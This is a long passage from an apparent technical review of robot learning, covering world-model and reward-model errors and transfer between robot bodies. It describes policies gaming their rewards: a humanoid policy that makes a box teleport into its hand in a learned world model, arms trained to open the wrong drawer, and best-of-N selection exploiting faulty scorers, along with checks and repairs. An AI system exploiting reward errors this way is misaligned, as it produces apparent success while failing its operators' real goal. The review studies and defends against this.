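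Learned simulators and learned reward models both make errors, and training can exploit those errors. The evidence comes from moving policies from a simulator or world model to a physical robot, and from tests run only in simulation. None of it comes from moving a policy or a reward between robot bodies, although some of the reward models are meant to work for any robot.

### A box that jumped into the robot's hand

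A world model generates a few frames of video, then generates the next few from its own output. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain that a small mistake in one frame therefore carries over into all the later ones. They add that as the policy changes during training, it chooses actions that were rare in the recordings, where the predictions are least reliable. They call the resulting mismatch between predicted and real outcomes *hallucination*. These mistakes can also make a policy look more successful than it is. When *DreamTrue* (2026) used world models to predict how often policies would succeed, the older models tended to show failed grasps as completed ones.

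Amigo and colleagues wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. They recorded 16.5 hours of the robot moving and handling things, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained the policy entirely inside that model. A reward network scored each predicted image on whether it looked like part of a demonstration of the task.

The policy found two ways to collect reward without grasping anything. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed well away from the box and the box moved towards it, as if pulled by an "invisible force". The reward network may have been working correctly both times, because an image of a robot holding a box should score well, even though the image was false in this case.

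To correct the world model, Amigo and colleagues ran the policies that exploited it on the real robot, recorded what happened, and trained the model further on the old and new recordings together. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data. The transferability approach in the previous section also used a little robot time to find out where a simulator was wrong, but it then avoided those places instead of correcting the simulator.

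They used the same general method for two other robots, each with its own world model and policy. The table shows the number of successes in ten attempts on hardware. They ran PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in the same world models.

| Task and robot | Amigo and colleagues' method | PPO | Copying demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a box (G1 humanoid) | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Push a cube into a goal (Go2 quadruped) | 9 | 4 | 6, counting cubes that only got close |
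| Push a T-shaped block into place (Flexiv arm) | 9 | 1 | not tested |

So a policy trained in a corrected world model can work on hardware. It is unclear how much the correction contributed, because the hardware comparison includes no policy trained in the uncorrected model. For the box, 8 successes out of 10 is no real improvement on the 7 from copying demonstrations. PPO succeeded only once, which shows that a corrected world model isn't enough by itself. But PPO also learned less well inside the model, so its failures may not come from exploiting the model.

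The cube task produced a clearer case of specification gaming. Images that resembled a demonstration earned a reward of 1, and images of the cube in the goal earned 10. When attempts lasted 64 steps, the PPO policy learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting rewards of 1. This behaviour does not depend on an error in the world model, so it would earn the same reward on the real robot. The team doubled the length of the attempts before training the PPO policy that they ran on hardware.

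### Limiting the damage from bad predictions

Jiang and colleagues start many of the simulated attempts shortly before the difficult part of the task, so that errors have fewer frames to build up. They also record new attempts with the partly trained policy and use them to update the world model. They tested this on LIBERO, a set of tasks in a physics simulator, using the world model in place of the simulator during training. The starting policy was a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. Its average success rate rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, while an older world-model method with the same number of recorded attempts reached 50.9%.

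Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the world model fixed and reduce the reward for doubtful predictions. They first compare predicted video with what the camera recorded after the same actions, using measures of appearance, depth, motion and image quality. The average gives a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, where higher is worse. A second network then learns to estimate H without the real video, which doesn't exist during training in the world model. The reward R becomes

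R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where α sets the strength of the discount. With α = 0.3, a predicted success with H = 0.8 keeps 76% of its reward.

In a small test, people marked 18 of 50 short clips as hallucinated. The detector scored the marked clip higher than the unmarked one in 94% of pairs. A score based on image quality alone did so in 31%, which is worse than chance, so image quality is not a reliable sign that a clip is accurate.

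The effect on the policies was smaller. Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks was 63.7% with the discount and 60.9% without it. The discount raised success by 8.0 points on one group and 2.6 on another. It lowered success by 2.4 points on the third, although a stronger discount raised it by 2.2. On a physical robot that had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand, the policy trained with the discount succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for the policy trained without it and 27 for the starting policy, but differences this small could easily be luck.

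There is also a reason to expect the discount to fail when real successes are rare. The learning algorithm doesn't use R̂ directly. It compares the attempts in a group, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose that one attempt in a group of eight is a false success with a discounted reward of r, and the other seven earn nothing. The average is r/8 and the standard deviation is r/√8, so the false success gets

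(r − r/8) / (r/√8) ≈ 2.47,

whatever the value of r. The division has cancelled the discount. It can make a difference only if the group also contains other rewarded attempts, such as real successes with a lower H. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this case, which follows from their formula.

### A reward model that accepts the wrong drawer

A reward model can give wrong scores even when the physics is accurate. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these errors can occur while the robot gets better at its task, which makes them easy to miss.

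In their main task, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already slightly open. A *wrong-object failure* was an attempt in which the robot failed at the task but pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

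They then fine-tuned copies of this policy with different rewards. Some copies used Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that takes eight frames of video and the instruction and outputs a probability of success. Others used RoboReward-8B, another general-purpose reward model, which grades attempts from 1 to 5. As a control, some copies were trained on the true opening of the middle drawer, which the simulator can measure exactly. Each run used 5,040 attempts, and the researchers tested every fine-tuned policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

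| Reward used in fine-tuning | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 5 | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| True drawer opening | 5 | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Both reward models raised success but also raised wrong-object failures by more than 10 points. The control raised success more and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged. Since the task, the starting policy and the learning algorithm were the same, the reward must have caused the difference. The result was similar but weaker with a second starting policy on another drawer layout, where Robometer training raised wrong-object failures by 3.8 points.

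Luo and colleagues also ran the policies, without further training, on a physical Franka Research 3 arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Each row of the next table covers 120 attempts. For the trained policies, this means 40 attempts for each of three training runs.

| Policy on the physical arm | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
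| After Robometer training | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After training on the true drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The differences in success are too small to be sure of, but anyone who measured only success would have seen it rise from 10.8% to 17.5% and concluded that the training had worked. Unlike the box that jumped into a hand, the wrong-object behaviour doesn't depend on any error in the physics, so it carried over to hardware intact.

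### Why successes and wrong-object failures rise together

The explanation uses an idealised form of fine-tuning, in which the policy pays a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀. Let τ be one whole attempt and R(τ) its score. The aim is to maximise

E[R(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average is over attempts by the new policy π. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the same attempts, which measures how far the two policies differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, set the derivative with respect to each π(τ) to zero, with a multiplier ν to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

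R(τ) − β[log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) + 1] − ν = 0.

Rearranging gives log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) = R(τ)/β plus a constant, and therefore

π*(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(R(τ)/β).

The best policy makes each attempt more or less common according to the exponential of its score. The drawer example below applies this to the initial shares of the three outcomes, using one illustrative score for each outcome and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Initial share | Illustrative score | exp(score/β) | Share × exponential | New share |
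|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0.631 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.468 | 22.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 48.2% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 2.124. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, although successes have the higher score. The share of other failures, such as attempts in which the robot never moves a drawer, shrinks.

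When β is large, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β, and an outcome with initial share p and average score r̄ ends up with a share of roughly

p × [1 + (r̄ − average score of all attempts)/β].

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average attempt. The average in the example is 0.33, and wrong-object failures score 0.60. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, wrong-object failures score below average. With β set so that success again reaches 29.7%, the share of wrong-object failures falls to 12.0%.

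When β is very small, the highest scores determine what training favours. Luo and colleagues saw this in a restricted version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed random inputs to the policy. Some wrong-object failures had the highest scores. In one run, these failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. The designer could at least have noticed this problem from the falling success rate.

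The formula only approximates ordinary fine-tuning, because it accounts for changes in how often existing behaviours occur but not for new behaviours. When Luo and colleagues applied it to Robometer's actual scores, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over all eight Robometer runs, including three that repeated the experiment, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2.

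### How a good accuracy figure hides the fault

A designer would probably test a reward model before using it, and Robometer passes the usual test. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85.0% of the time. This figure is the *AUROC*, and random guessing would score 50%.

The 424 failures consisted of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others. The overall figure is an average of the figures for the two kinds, weighted by their numbers:

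0.850 = (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914.

Robometer is good at distinguishing successes from attempts that achieved little, but hardly better than chance at distinguishing the right drawer from the wrong one. Wrong-object failures barely affect the average because they are only 17% of all failures. Even if Robometer had scored all of them above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

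Luo and colleagues looked for the cause by rescoring the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores collapsed, so Robometer does use the instruction. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer registers that the task is to open a drawer but not which drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

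### A check to run before training

Since an outcome grows when it scores above the attempts it competes with, a designer can look for trouble before spending anything on training:

1. Run the initial policy, which took between 120 and 512 attempts in these experiments.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, from the simulator's records or by watching the videos.
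3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can take the place of any other attempt, so the check compares the average score for these failures with the average for all attempts. Robometer's averages were 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so the check flags a problem. It also flags one on videos of the physical arm, where the averages were 0.59 and 0.10.

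A second simulated task was a harder test of the check. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose between the cubes by position, not colour. Stacking the decoy therefore competed with stacking the target, so the check compared the scores for those two outcomes. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second of the two positions. Luo and colleagues wrote down a prediction for each of three placements before training.

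| Placement | Score for stacking target | Score for stacking decoy | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

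All three predictions were right. The first two placements use the same cubes and reward model but swap the cubes' positions, and this swap determined whether training made the fault much worse or removed it. In the third placement, Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue decoy. This lowered the average score for the second position, so the policy learned to take the cube from the first position even when the decoy was near-red.

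The check was right in all nine experiments across both tasks, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. However, nine is a small number, and every experiment involves a robot acting on the wrong object. The designer also has to think of the failure in advance. In the illustrative example, the average score for all failures is 0.27, below the overall average of 0.33, so the check would have found nothing wrong if nobody had labelled wrong-object failures separately.

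### Putting the other objects back

Robometer rewards a wrong-object failure because the images show that a drawer has moved. To remove that evidence, Luo and colleagues went back over the eight frames after each simulated attempt. They restored the recorded state for each frame, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the image again. Robometer then scored the new images, in which the upper drawer no longer appears to have moved in a wrong-object failure.

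This lowered the average score for wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. After training with the re-rendered reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, close to the changes in the control. On the physical arm, these policies had 18.3% success and 10.8% wrong-object failures. In the stacking placement where Robometer had done the most damage, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

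Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced the successes from 88 to 25. In 85 of its 88 successes, the initial policy had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't be used directly when the robot trains on hardware. The repair also hides side effects. A robot that opens the middle drawer and then pulls out the upper one gets the same reward as one that leaves the upper drawer alone. If the owner minds, the reward needs another term.

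### Choosing the best of many actions

A frozen policy normally can't find new loopholes, but that changes if the robot draws several candidate actions from the policy and a scoring program picks one. Roboticists call this *best-of-N selection*, where N is the number of candidates. It often improves a policy's performance without retraining, but because it searches for high scores, it can exploit errors in the scoring program just as training can.

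In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 simulated tasks in which a robot had to avoid obstacles and simulated human hands. For each candidate, the scorer predicted the next five time steps in its own copy of the simulator and weighted safety and progress equally. They introduced errors into this copy, either by adding about 10 cm of noise to the predicted positions of objects or by making the arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

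| | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty scorers | 75 candidates, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

On average, a faulty scorer was slightly better than none, but it lost most of the improvement in safety. In some groups of tasks, adding candidates made the results worse. With the scorer that made the arm respond too strongly, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so the figures show that this can happen, but not how often.

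A safety filter that relied on the same predictions would not solve the problem. The researchers took saved decisions and discarded every candidate that the scorer with noisy positions predicted to be unsafe. The chosen action was still unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates, rising to 161 with 75. A larger set is more likely to contain an unsafe action that the scorer predicts to be both safe and productive. Choosing at random, with better odds for higher-scoring candidates, helped a little. For the scorer with the over-responsive arm, it raised safe completion over all 60 tasks from 47.8% to 52.2%.

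Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found a more extreme failure with a learned scorer, also in simulation. One author compared 300 pairs of short clips of a robot arm at a drawer and marked which was better, and the scorer learned from these choices. Where the author had a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. A policy that copied demonstrations opened the drawer in 10 of 10 attempts. The researchers let a planner generate 256 variations on that policy's plan at every step and favour those with high scores. The drawer opened in all 20 attempts when the planner favoured high scores slightly, but in none of 20 when it favoured them strongly. With the true reward in place of the learned one, the planner did better than the copying policy, so the failure came from the learned scorer.

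Their theory explains why accuracy on ordinary clips is little protection. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the N candidates. In the worst case, the whole error falls on one candidate, which gets e points too many while the others get none. The average error is then e/N and the standard deviation is e√(N − 1)/N, so the lucky candidate's score is too high, relative to the average, by

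e − e/N = σ√(N − 1).

With 256 candidates this is about 16σ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 256 will typically be no more than about 3.3 standard deviations above the average. The top candidate is then guaranteed to be better than an average one only if the spread of the scorer's errors is less than about a fifth of the spread of its scores. Real errors are usually less unfavourable than this, but in a test with a scorer trained on 500 computer-labelled pairs, best-of-N selection did worse than a single noisy action once N reached 16. Labelling the planner's own trajectories and adding them to the training data helped most. Amigo and colleagues did much the same for their world model when they ran the exploiting policies on the robot.

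Planning with an imperfect model can still help if the robot does it sparingly. *Back on Track* (2026) planned with a world model only when a monitor detected that an attempt was going wrong. Over 3,000 paired trials, success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The planner rescued 369 attempts that would have failed and spoiled 102 that would have succeeded. On one task, the world model predicted that the robot would successfully grasp a thin wine bottle, but the robot sometimes tipped it over.

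### Rewards for unfinished tasks

Image-based rewards also give false positives for tasks the robot has only partly completed. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, asked a general vision-language model whether a simulated robot had moved a can to its place. The model wrongly answered yes for 26.1% of the clips showing an unfinished task, often as soon as the robot had picked up the can.

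Because a policy fails most of the time when it begins to learn, that rate can mean that most rewards go to failures. Suppose the policy succeeds in 10 of its first 1,000 attempts, and the reward model recognises all 10. If it also rewards 26.1% of the 990 failures, or about 258, then 96% of all rewards go to failures. In a different task, fitting a nut onto a peg, Gumbsch and colleagues saw the predicted reward climb throughout training while the true success rate stayed at zero.

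Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction. A second model proposes more exact wordings, such as a description of the finished scene, and a program tests each one on clips from a few demonstrations. False positives count 100 times as much as missed successes. For the can, the best wording cut false positives from 26.1% to zero but made the reward model miss 31.2% of real successes, which was a good trade for training. When a physical Franka arm learned to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after around 100 attempts was about 20% higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original, and roughly equal to the rate with a hand-written success test.

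The zero comes from the same three demonstrations that the computer used to choose the wording, so the rate on new attempts may be higher. The demonstrations also all show the right task at some stage of completion, never a wrong one, so an instruction could pass this test and still reward the robot for opening the wrong drawer.

Other work has found similar errors in models built for robotics. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model, gave full marks to a real robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as asked. *VLAW* (2026) reduced false positives by accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8, though the test covered 40 attempts.

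Rewording an instruction can change the score a reward model gives, even when the meaning stays the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, had models score videos of real robots using several versions of each instruction. When they rephrased an action as a goal, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 labelled the same video a success under one wording and a failure under another in 30.0% of cases. RoboReward-8B, which was trained specifically on scored robot videos, did so in 11.4% of cases. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and RoboReward-8B is also one of the two models whose rewards trained the robot arm to open the wrong drawer.

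## What goes wrong when a trained policy is run on a different body?

Most trained policies cannot run on a different robot, because a neural network normally has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. A network built for 12 joints cannot take readings from 20. Even when the numbers match, the same output can have different effects on different robots. Suppose a policy outputs a target joint angle 0.1 radians away from the current one. The PD controller multiplies that difference by a gain to get a torque. The gains that Oh and colleagues calculated for PolyMorph are 25 for the four-legged Go1 and 260 for the humanoid Atlas, so the same command produces 2.5 newton-metres on Go1 and 26 on Atlas.

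Researchers have therefore built policies designed to work on many bodies. The reported failures of these policies are mostly falls and stumbles, which look like capability failures, but few studies measured enough to rule out gaming. The evidence comes from tests that changed the body within a simulator, and from hardware trials that changed the body and moved from simulation to reality at the same time.

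### How one policy can control many bodies

The design in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* gives the network a description of each joint along with the joint's current readings. The description comes from the robot's URDF, a standard file that lists its parts, joints and motors. If d_j is the description of joint j and o_j its readings, the network first calculates

z_j = w(d_j) × f(o_j)

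for each joint, where w and f are learned functions, and adds the results together. The sum has the same length however many joints there are. The network combines it with the operator's command and readings such as the body's tilt to get a summary h, and then calculates the action for each joint separately:

a_j = μ(d_j, h, z_j).

The function μ is the same for every joint, so it runs 12 times for a robot with 12 joints. It processes a knee on a new robot roughly as it processed similar knees in training.

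PolyMorph also reads the URDF and produces one output per joint. It has slots for up to 15 driven joints and fills unused slots with zeros. Its network passes information mainly between physically connected parts of the robot.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, instead gave the policy no description of the robot's body, because measuring a body takes work and the description goes out of date as parts wear. Their network has outputs for a long list of possible joints, and each robot uses the outputs for the joints it has. The policy infers the body's other properties from up to 18 seconds of recent experience. For example, if it commands a wheel to turn and the robot does not roll, that is evidence about the body. The policy keeps this memory after a fall, so it can use what happened in the first attempt during the second. When Liu and colleagues ran four humanoids in simulation,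 the network's internal activity was nearly the same for all of them during the first second but clearly different after five seconds.

The weights of such a policy stay frozen on the new robot, but its behaviour is less fixed than that of an ordinary frozen policy because it can settle on movements it never used on any training body. The objective adds up reward over several attempts on the same body, so training favours experiments that risk an early fall if they lead to better walking later. This is sensible in a simulator, but the owner of an expensive humanoid may give the first fall much more weight than the objective does.

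### A thousand generated robots

The embodiment scaling study tested whether variety in training helps, using 1,012 generated robot designs: 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 hexapods. The designs differed in part sizes, joint limits and number of knees per leg. Other properties, such as motor type, stayed the same within each class. The researchers set aside about a fifth of the robots for testing. They then trained a single network to copy the individual expert policies of the other 817 by minimising the squared difference between its actions and theirs.

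This network earned an average reward of 18 on the mixed test set when trained on 5% of the training robots, and nearly 30 when trained on all of them. Adding more recordings from the same 5% soon stopped helping. Performance on quadrupeds and hexapods stopped improving after about 100 training robots of their own class, while performance on humanoids was still improving at the end. On the mixed set, the network trained on all the robots earned two to five times as much reward as networks trained on a single class. These results are good evidence for transfer between similar robots, but they don't show that a policy trained only on quadrupeds can control a humanoid.

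The researchers also ran the full network on physical Unitree Go2 and H1 robots. Neither was in the training set, although similar robots were. The Go2 walked steadily on grass, cobblestones and gravel. The H1 walked less well, even on a flat laboratory floor, which the researchers take as a sign that training needs more varied humanoids. They may be right, but the H1 test changed both the body and the setting, from simulation to hardware. Testing the same physical robot with a policy trained only on a simulated H1 would show how much each change contributed to the worse walking.

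In another test, the Go2 walked with a stable limp when its right rear knee was restricted. The paper describes the restriction once as a cut *to* 20% of the normal limits and once as a cut *by* 20%, so it is unclear how hard the test was.

The scaling results in simulation are all measured in reward, which can't reveal gaming. This is a bigger problem than it would be for a single robot, since nobody can easily watch 817 experts. If some of them had found a loophole, such as Bora's twisted waist, the network would have copied it and carried it over to similar new robots. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened.

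### Working out the body by trying

Liu and colleagues scored LocoFormer from 0 to 1 on how far the robot got towards a random goal, a measure separate from the reward. They trained the policy on about 100,000 generated robots with two or four legs, some of them with wheels. They tested it on simulated versions of ten real robots it had not trained on, each in 1,000 environments with rough ground.

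| Policy | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) | GR1 (humanoid) | A1 (quadruped) | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Given a description of the body, short memory | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Same training as LocoFormer, older type of network | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
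| Trained on the target robot itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The averages are close to those of policies trained on each robot, but they don't show how the failures are distributed. TRON1's first score averages 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.31. For scores between 0 and 1 with that average, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.34, which happens when every run either succeeds completely or fails completely. So TRON1 probably failed almost outright in about one run in eight, rather than stopping a little short every time.

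The policy in the third row could remember only 64 time steps, a little over a second, and this short memory may have held it back. Its result is therefore not clear evidence that inferring a body works better than reading a description of it. Nobody has tested a description together with a long memory in this set-up.

Liu and colleagues also changed the bodies of physical robots. When they locked one knee of a walking Go2, the robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked stably on its third. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 or 8 seconds and then began to walk with larger thigh swings. These demonstrations come without success rates, so how often the policy adapts like this is unknown.

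Stepping in place is the behaviour here that looks most like gaming, but it was probably a temporary capability failure. The training reward includes a bonus of 1 for staying upright, and a robot can collect it by marching on the spot without risking a fall. But a policy would also step in place if its usual leg movements had become too small for its shortened legs, and the robot did start walking once it had more experience of its new body.

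### Missing and locked legs

PolyMorph's simulated tests measured the difference between each robot's velocity and the commanded velocity. The typical error was between 0.14 and 0.33 m/s on robots PolyMorph had trained on. The next table gives the errors for four robots it had not trained on.

| New robot in simulation | Speed error (m/s) | Turning error (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| B2, a 70 kg quadruped | 0.124 | 0.168 |
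| Solo12, a 2.5 kg quadruped | 0.254 | 0.124 |
| ANYmal-C without its left hind leg | 0.270 | 0.068 |
| Go1 on two legs | 0.323 | 0.180 |

The quadrupeds in training weighed between 11 and 52 kg. B2 is heavier than that and Solo12 is lighter. The policy had little trouble on B2, but Solo12 followed commands less precisely. Oh and colleagues conclude that the policy is reliable only for bodies within the training range.

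In hardware tests, two quadrupeds, Raibo1 and Raibo2, attempted a 50-metre outdoor route with slopes and steps. A run counted as a success if the robot finished without a fall, an emergency stop or help from the operator. The robots succeeded in all 20 runs on four legs, all 20 on three legs and 9 of 10 on two. In a three-legged configuration that training had not included, Raibo1 succeeded in 7 of 10. In all the three-legged runs, the fourth leg was locked but still attached, whereas the corresponding robots in training had neither the leg nor its weight. If the familiar and unfamiliar three-legged configurations were equally reliable, all three failures would fall in the unfamiliar group only about 3% of the time. The drop is therefore probably real, though ten runs are too few to estimate its size.

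Raibo1 usually recovered from slips, but in the failed runs it did not lift its swinging foot high enough, and the foot caught on branches or raised edges. This is most likely a capability failure, because the policy had not learned to carry a locked leg. But the reward includes a term for foot clearance, and nobody reported the term's value on the hardware. If it was as high as in simulation, the robot was lifting its feet as the reward required, and the requirement was too low for the route.

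PolyMorph compares its method with Metamorph, an older design for controlling many bodies. On a simulated three-legged Raibo1 that it had trained on, Metamorph did not fall, but its speed error was 1.136 m/s. The commands ranged from −1 to 2 m/s forwards and from −1 to 1 m/s sideways, so a robot that stayed where it was would have an error of roughly 1.05 to 1.15 m/s, depending on the method of averaging. Metamorph followed the turning commands fairly well, so the robot may have been turning on the spot, which is a safe way to avoid falling. Metamorph had probably got stuck in a poor solution rather than gaming its reward, because it earned less reward than PolyMorph, and a policy that successfully games its reward should score well on it.

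The same comparison included the design on which the scaling study's network is based. After this design was trained on PolyMorph's much smaller set of robots, two of the four new robots fell when it controlled them. A network that can accept any body still needs to be trained on enough bodies.

### Keeping the motion or keeping the goal

Ai and colleagues distinguish two ways a skill can transfer. In *motion-level transfer*, the new robot moves its hand the same way or makes the same contacts with an object, and only the joint angles change. In *strategy-level transfer*, the new robot reaches the same goal in a different way. Their example is a robot that unfolds a garment by shaking it. A weaker robot may not be able to shake hard enough, and should instead unfold it slowly, one fold at a time.

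Some invented numbers show why copying the motion can defeat its purpose. Suppose the first robot's hand moves up and down by 10 cm either side of a central point, three times a second. Its peak acceleration is

(2π × 3)² × 0.1 ≈ 36 m/s²,

or more than three times gravity. The hand drops away faster than the cloth can fall, so the cloth goes slack and then snaps tight. A weaker arm that follows the same path at half the speed reaches only a quarter of that acceleration, about 9 m/s². This is less than gravity, so the cloth stays taut and simply rides up and down, still folded.

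If the weaker arm is running a frozen policy, this is a capability failure. But if a designer trains a new policy on the weaker arm with a reward for following the original hand path, the arm can earn full reward while the garment stays folded, so the change of body has made it possible to game the reward.

A reward for the result avoids this because it lets the robot find another strategy, as the disabled ant in an earlier section did when it turned round and crawled on its hind legs. But that freedom also leaves more room for loopholes. If the designer measures unfolding by how much cloth a camera can see, for instance, a robot could score well by holding the garment closer to the lens. A reference motion rules out that trick, but it also rules out many useful strategies.

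Most results for walking are reported as rewards or speed errors, which don't show how the robot moved, so we can't tell which kind of transfer occurred. LocoFormer provides the clearest case of a new strategy. When Liu and colleagues locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it began to walk, and when they unlocked them, it went back to rolling. But the policy had trained on both walking and wheeled robots, so it may have switched between strategies it had already learned.

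### An arm held out to the side

A change in posture can also change the body a policy has to control, even if no part is replaced. Bora trained a simulated humanoid to walk with a policy that controlled the legs and waist, while a separate controller held the arms still. When an arm was later held out sideways, the robot fell. Its tilt reading rose from 0.24 to 0.97 in two seconds. The outstretched arm put a steady sideways load on the hip joint that already works hardest in walking, and the policy had never had to correct for such a load.

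Every motor and link was the same as in training, so checking a list of the robot's parts would not have revealed a new body. This is a capability failure because the robot did not do anything else competently.

Bora's remedy was to move the arms through poses and sequences at random speeds during training, and to include the arms' positions and velocities in the policy's observations. Later training with fast arm movements reduced the peak tilt during the fastest sequence from 0.34 to 0.21, again in a single training run.

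When the designer can't anticipate the new body, the usual alternative is to continue training the policy on it. Przystupa, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulated bodies in *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments*. They note that a policy given a description of its body still performs worse on a new body than it does after full retraining on that body. They found that adjusting less than 1% of the network's parameters was enough to measurably improve performance.

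That is useful when computing power is limited, and it suggests that many of these policies were already close to working. But further training can also lead a policy to exploit new loopholes in the reward. Przystupa and colleagues measure improvement with the same reward they use for training, so their results can't show whether any of the improvement came from gaming.

### Policies that recognise the laboratory

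Researchers often train one large robot-arm policy on recordings from many laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded attempts. When instructed in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three policies tested consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The two tasks came from different parts of the collection, so the policies had apparently ignored the instruction and responded to something in the scene that resembled the part containing the can task.

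Xing and colleagues call this *shortcut learning*, which means relying on features that have nothing to do with the task. They explain it with a simple model of two laboratories that share no camera views and no tasks. The strength of the link between view and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

4 / (C + 4),

where C measures the variety within the laboratories. It is the sum of four entropies, one for the views and one for the tasks in each laboratory. If each has one view and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the policy can ignore the instruction and go by the camera. If each has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the link falls to 1/3.

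Variety alone does not remove the clue. In the second case, the view still identifies the laboratory, which rules out half of the tasks. The link between view and task looks weaker because the policy still has to work out which of the remaining tasks to do. The clue disappears completely only if the laboratories share views or tasks.

A test on a physical arm supports this. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π₀, a large pretrained policy, on recordings that paired one camera position with one object and a second position with another. They then tested it with the pairings swapped. People rated how strongly the policy tended to do the wrong task, on a scale where 0 meant not at all.

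| Training recordings | Wrong-task rating | Success on swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images from the other position | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object broke the link even though neither original object appeared from a new angle. More variety can also make performance worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera views from 2 to 10 in a simulated test but gave each task its own view, success on new combinations dropped to zero.

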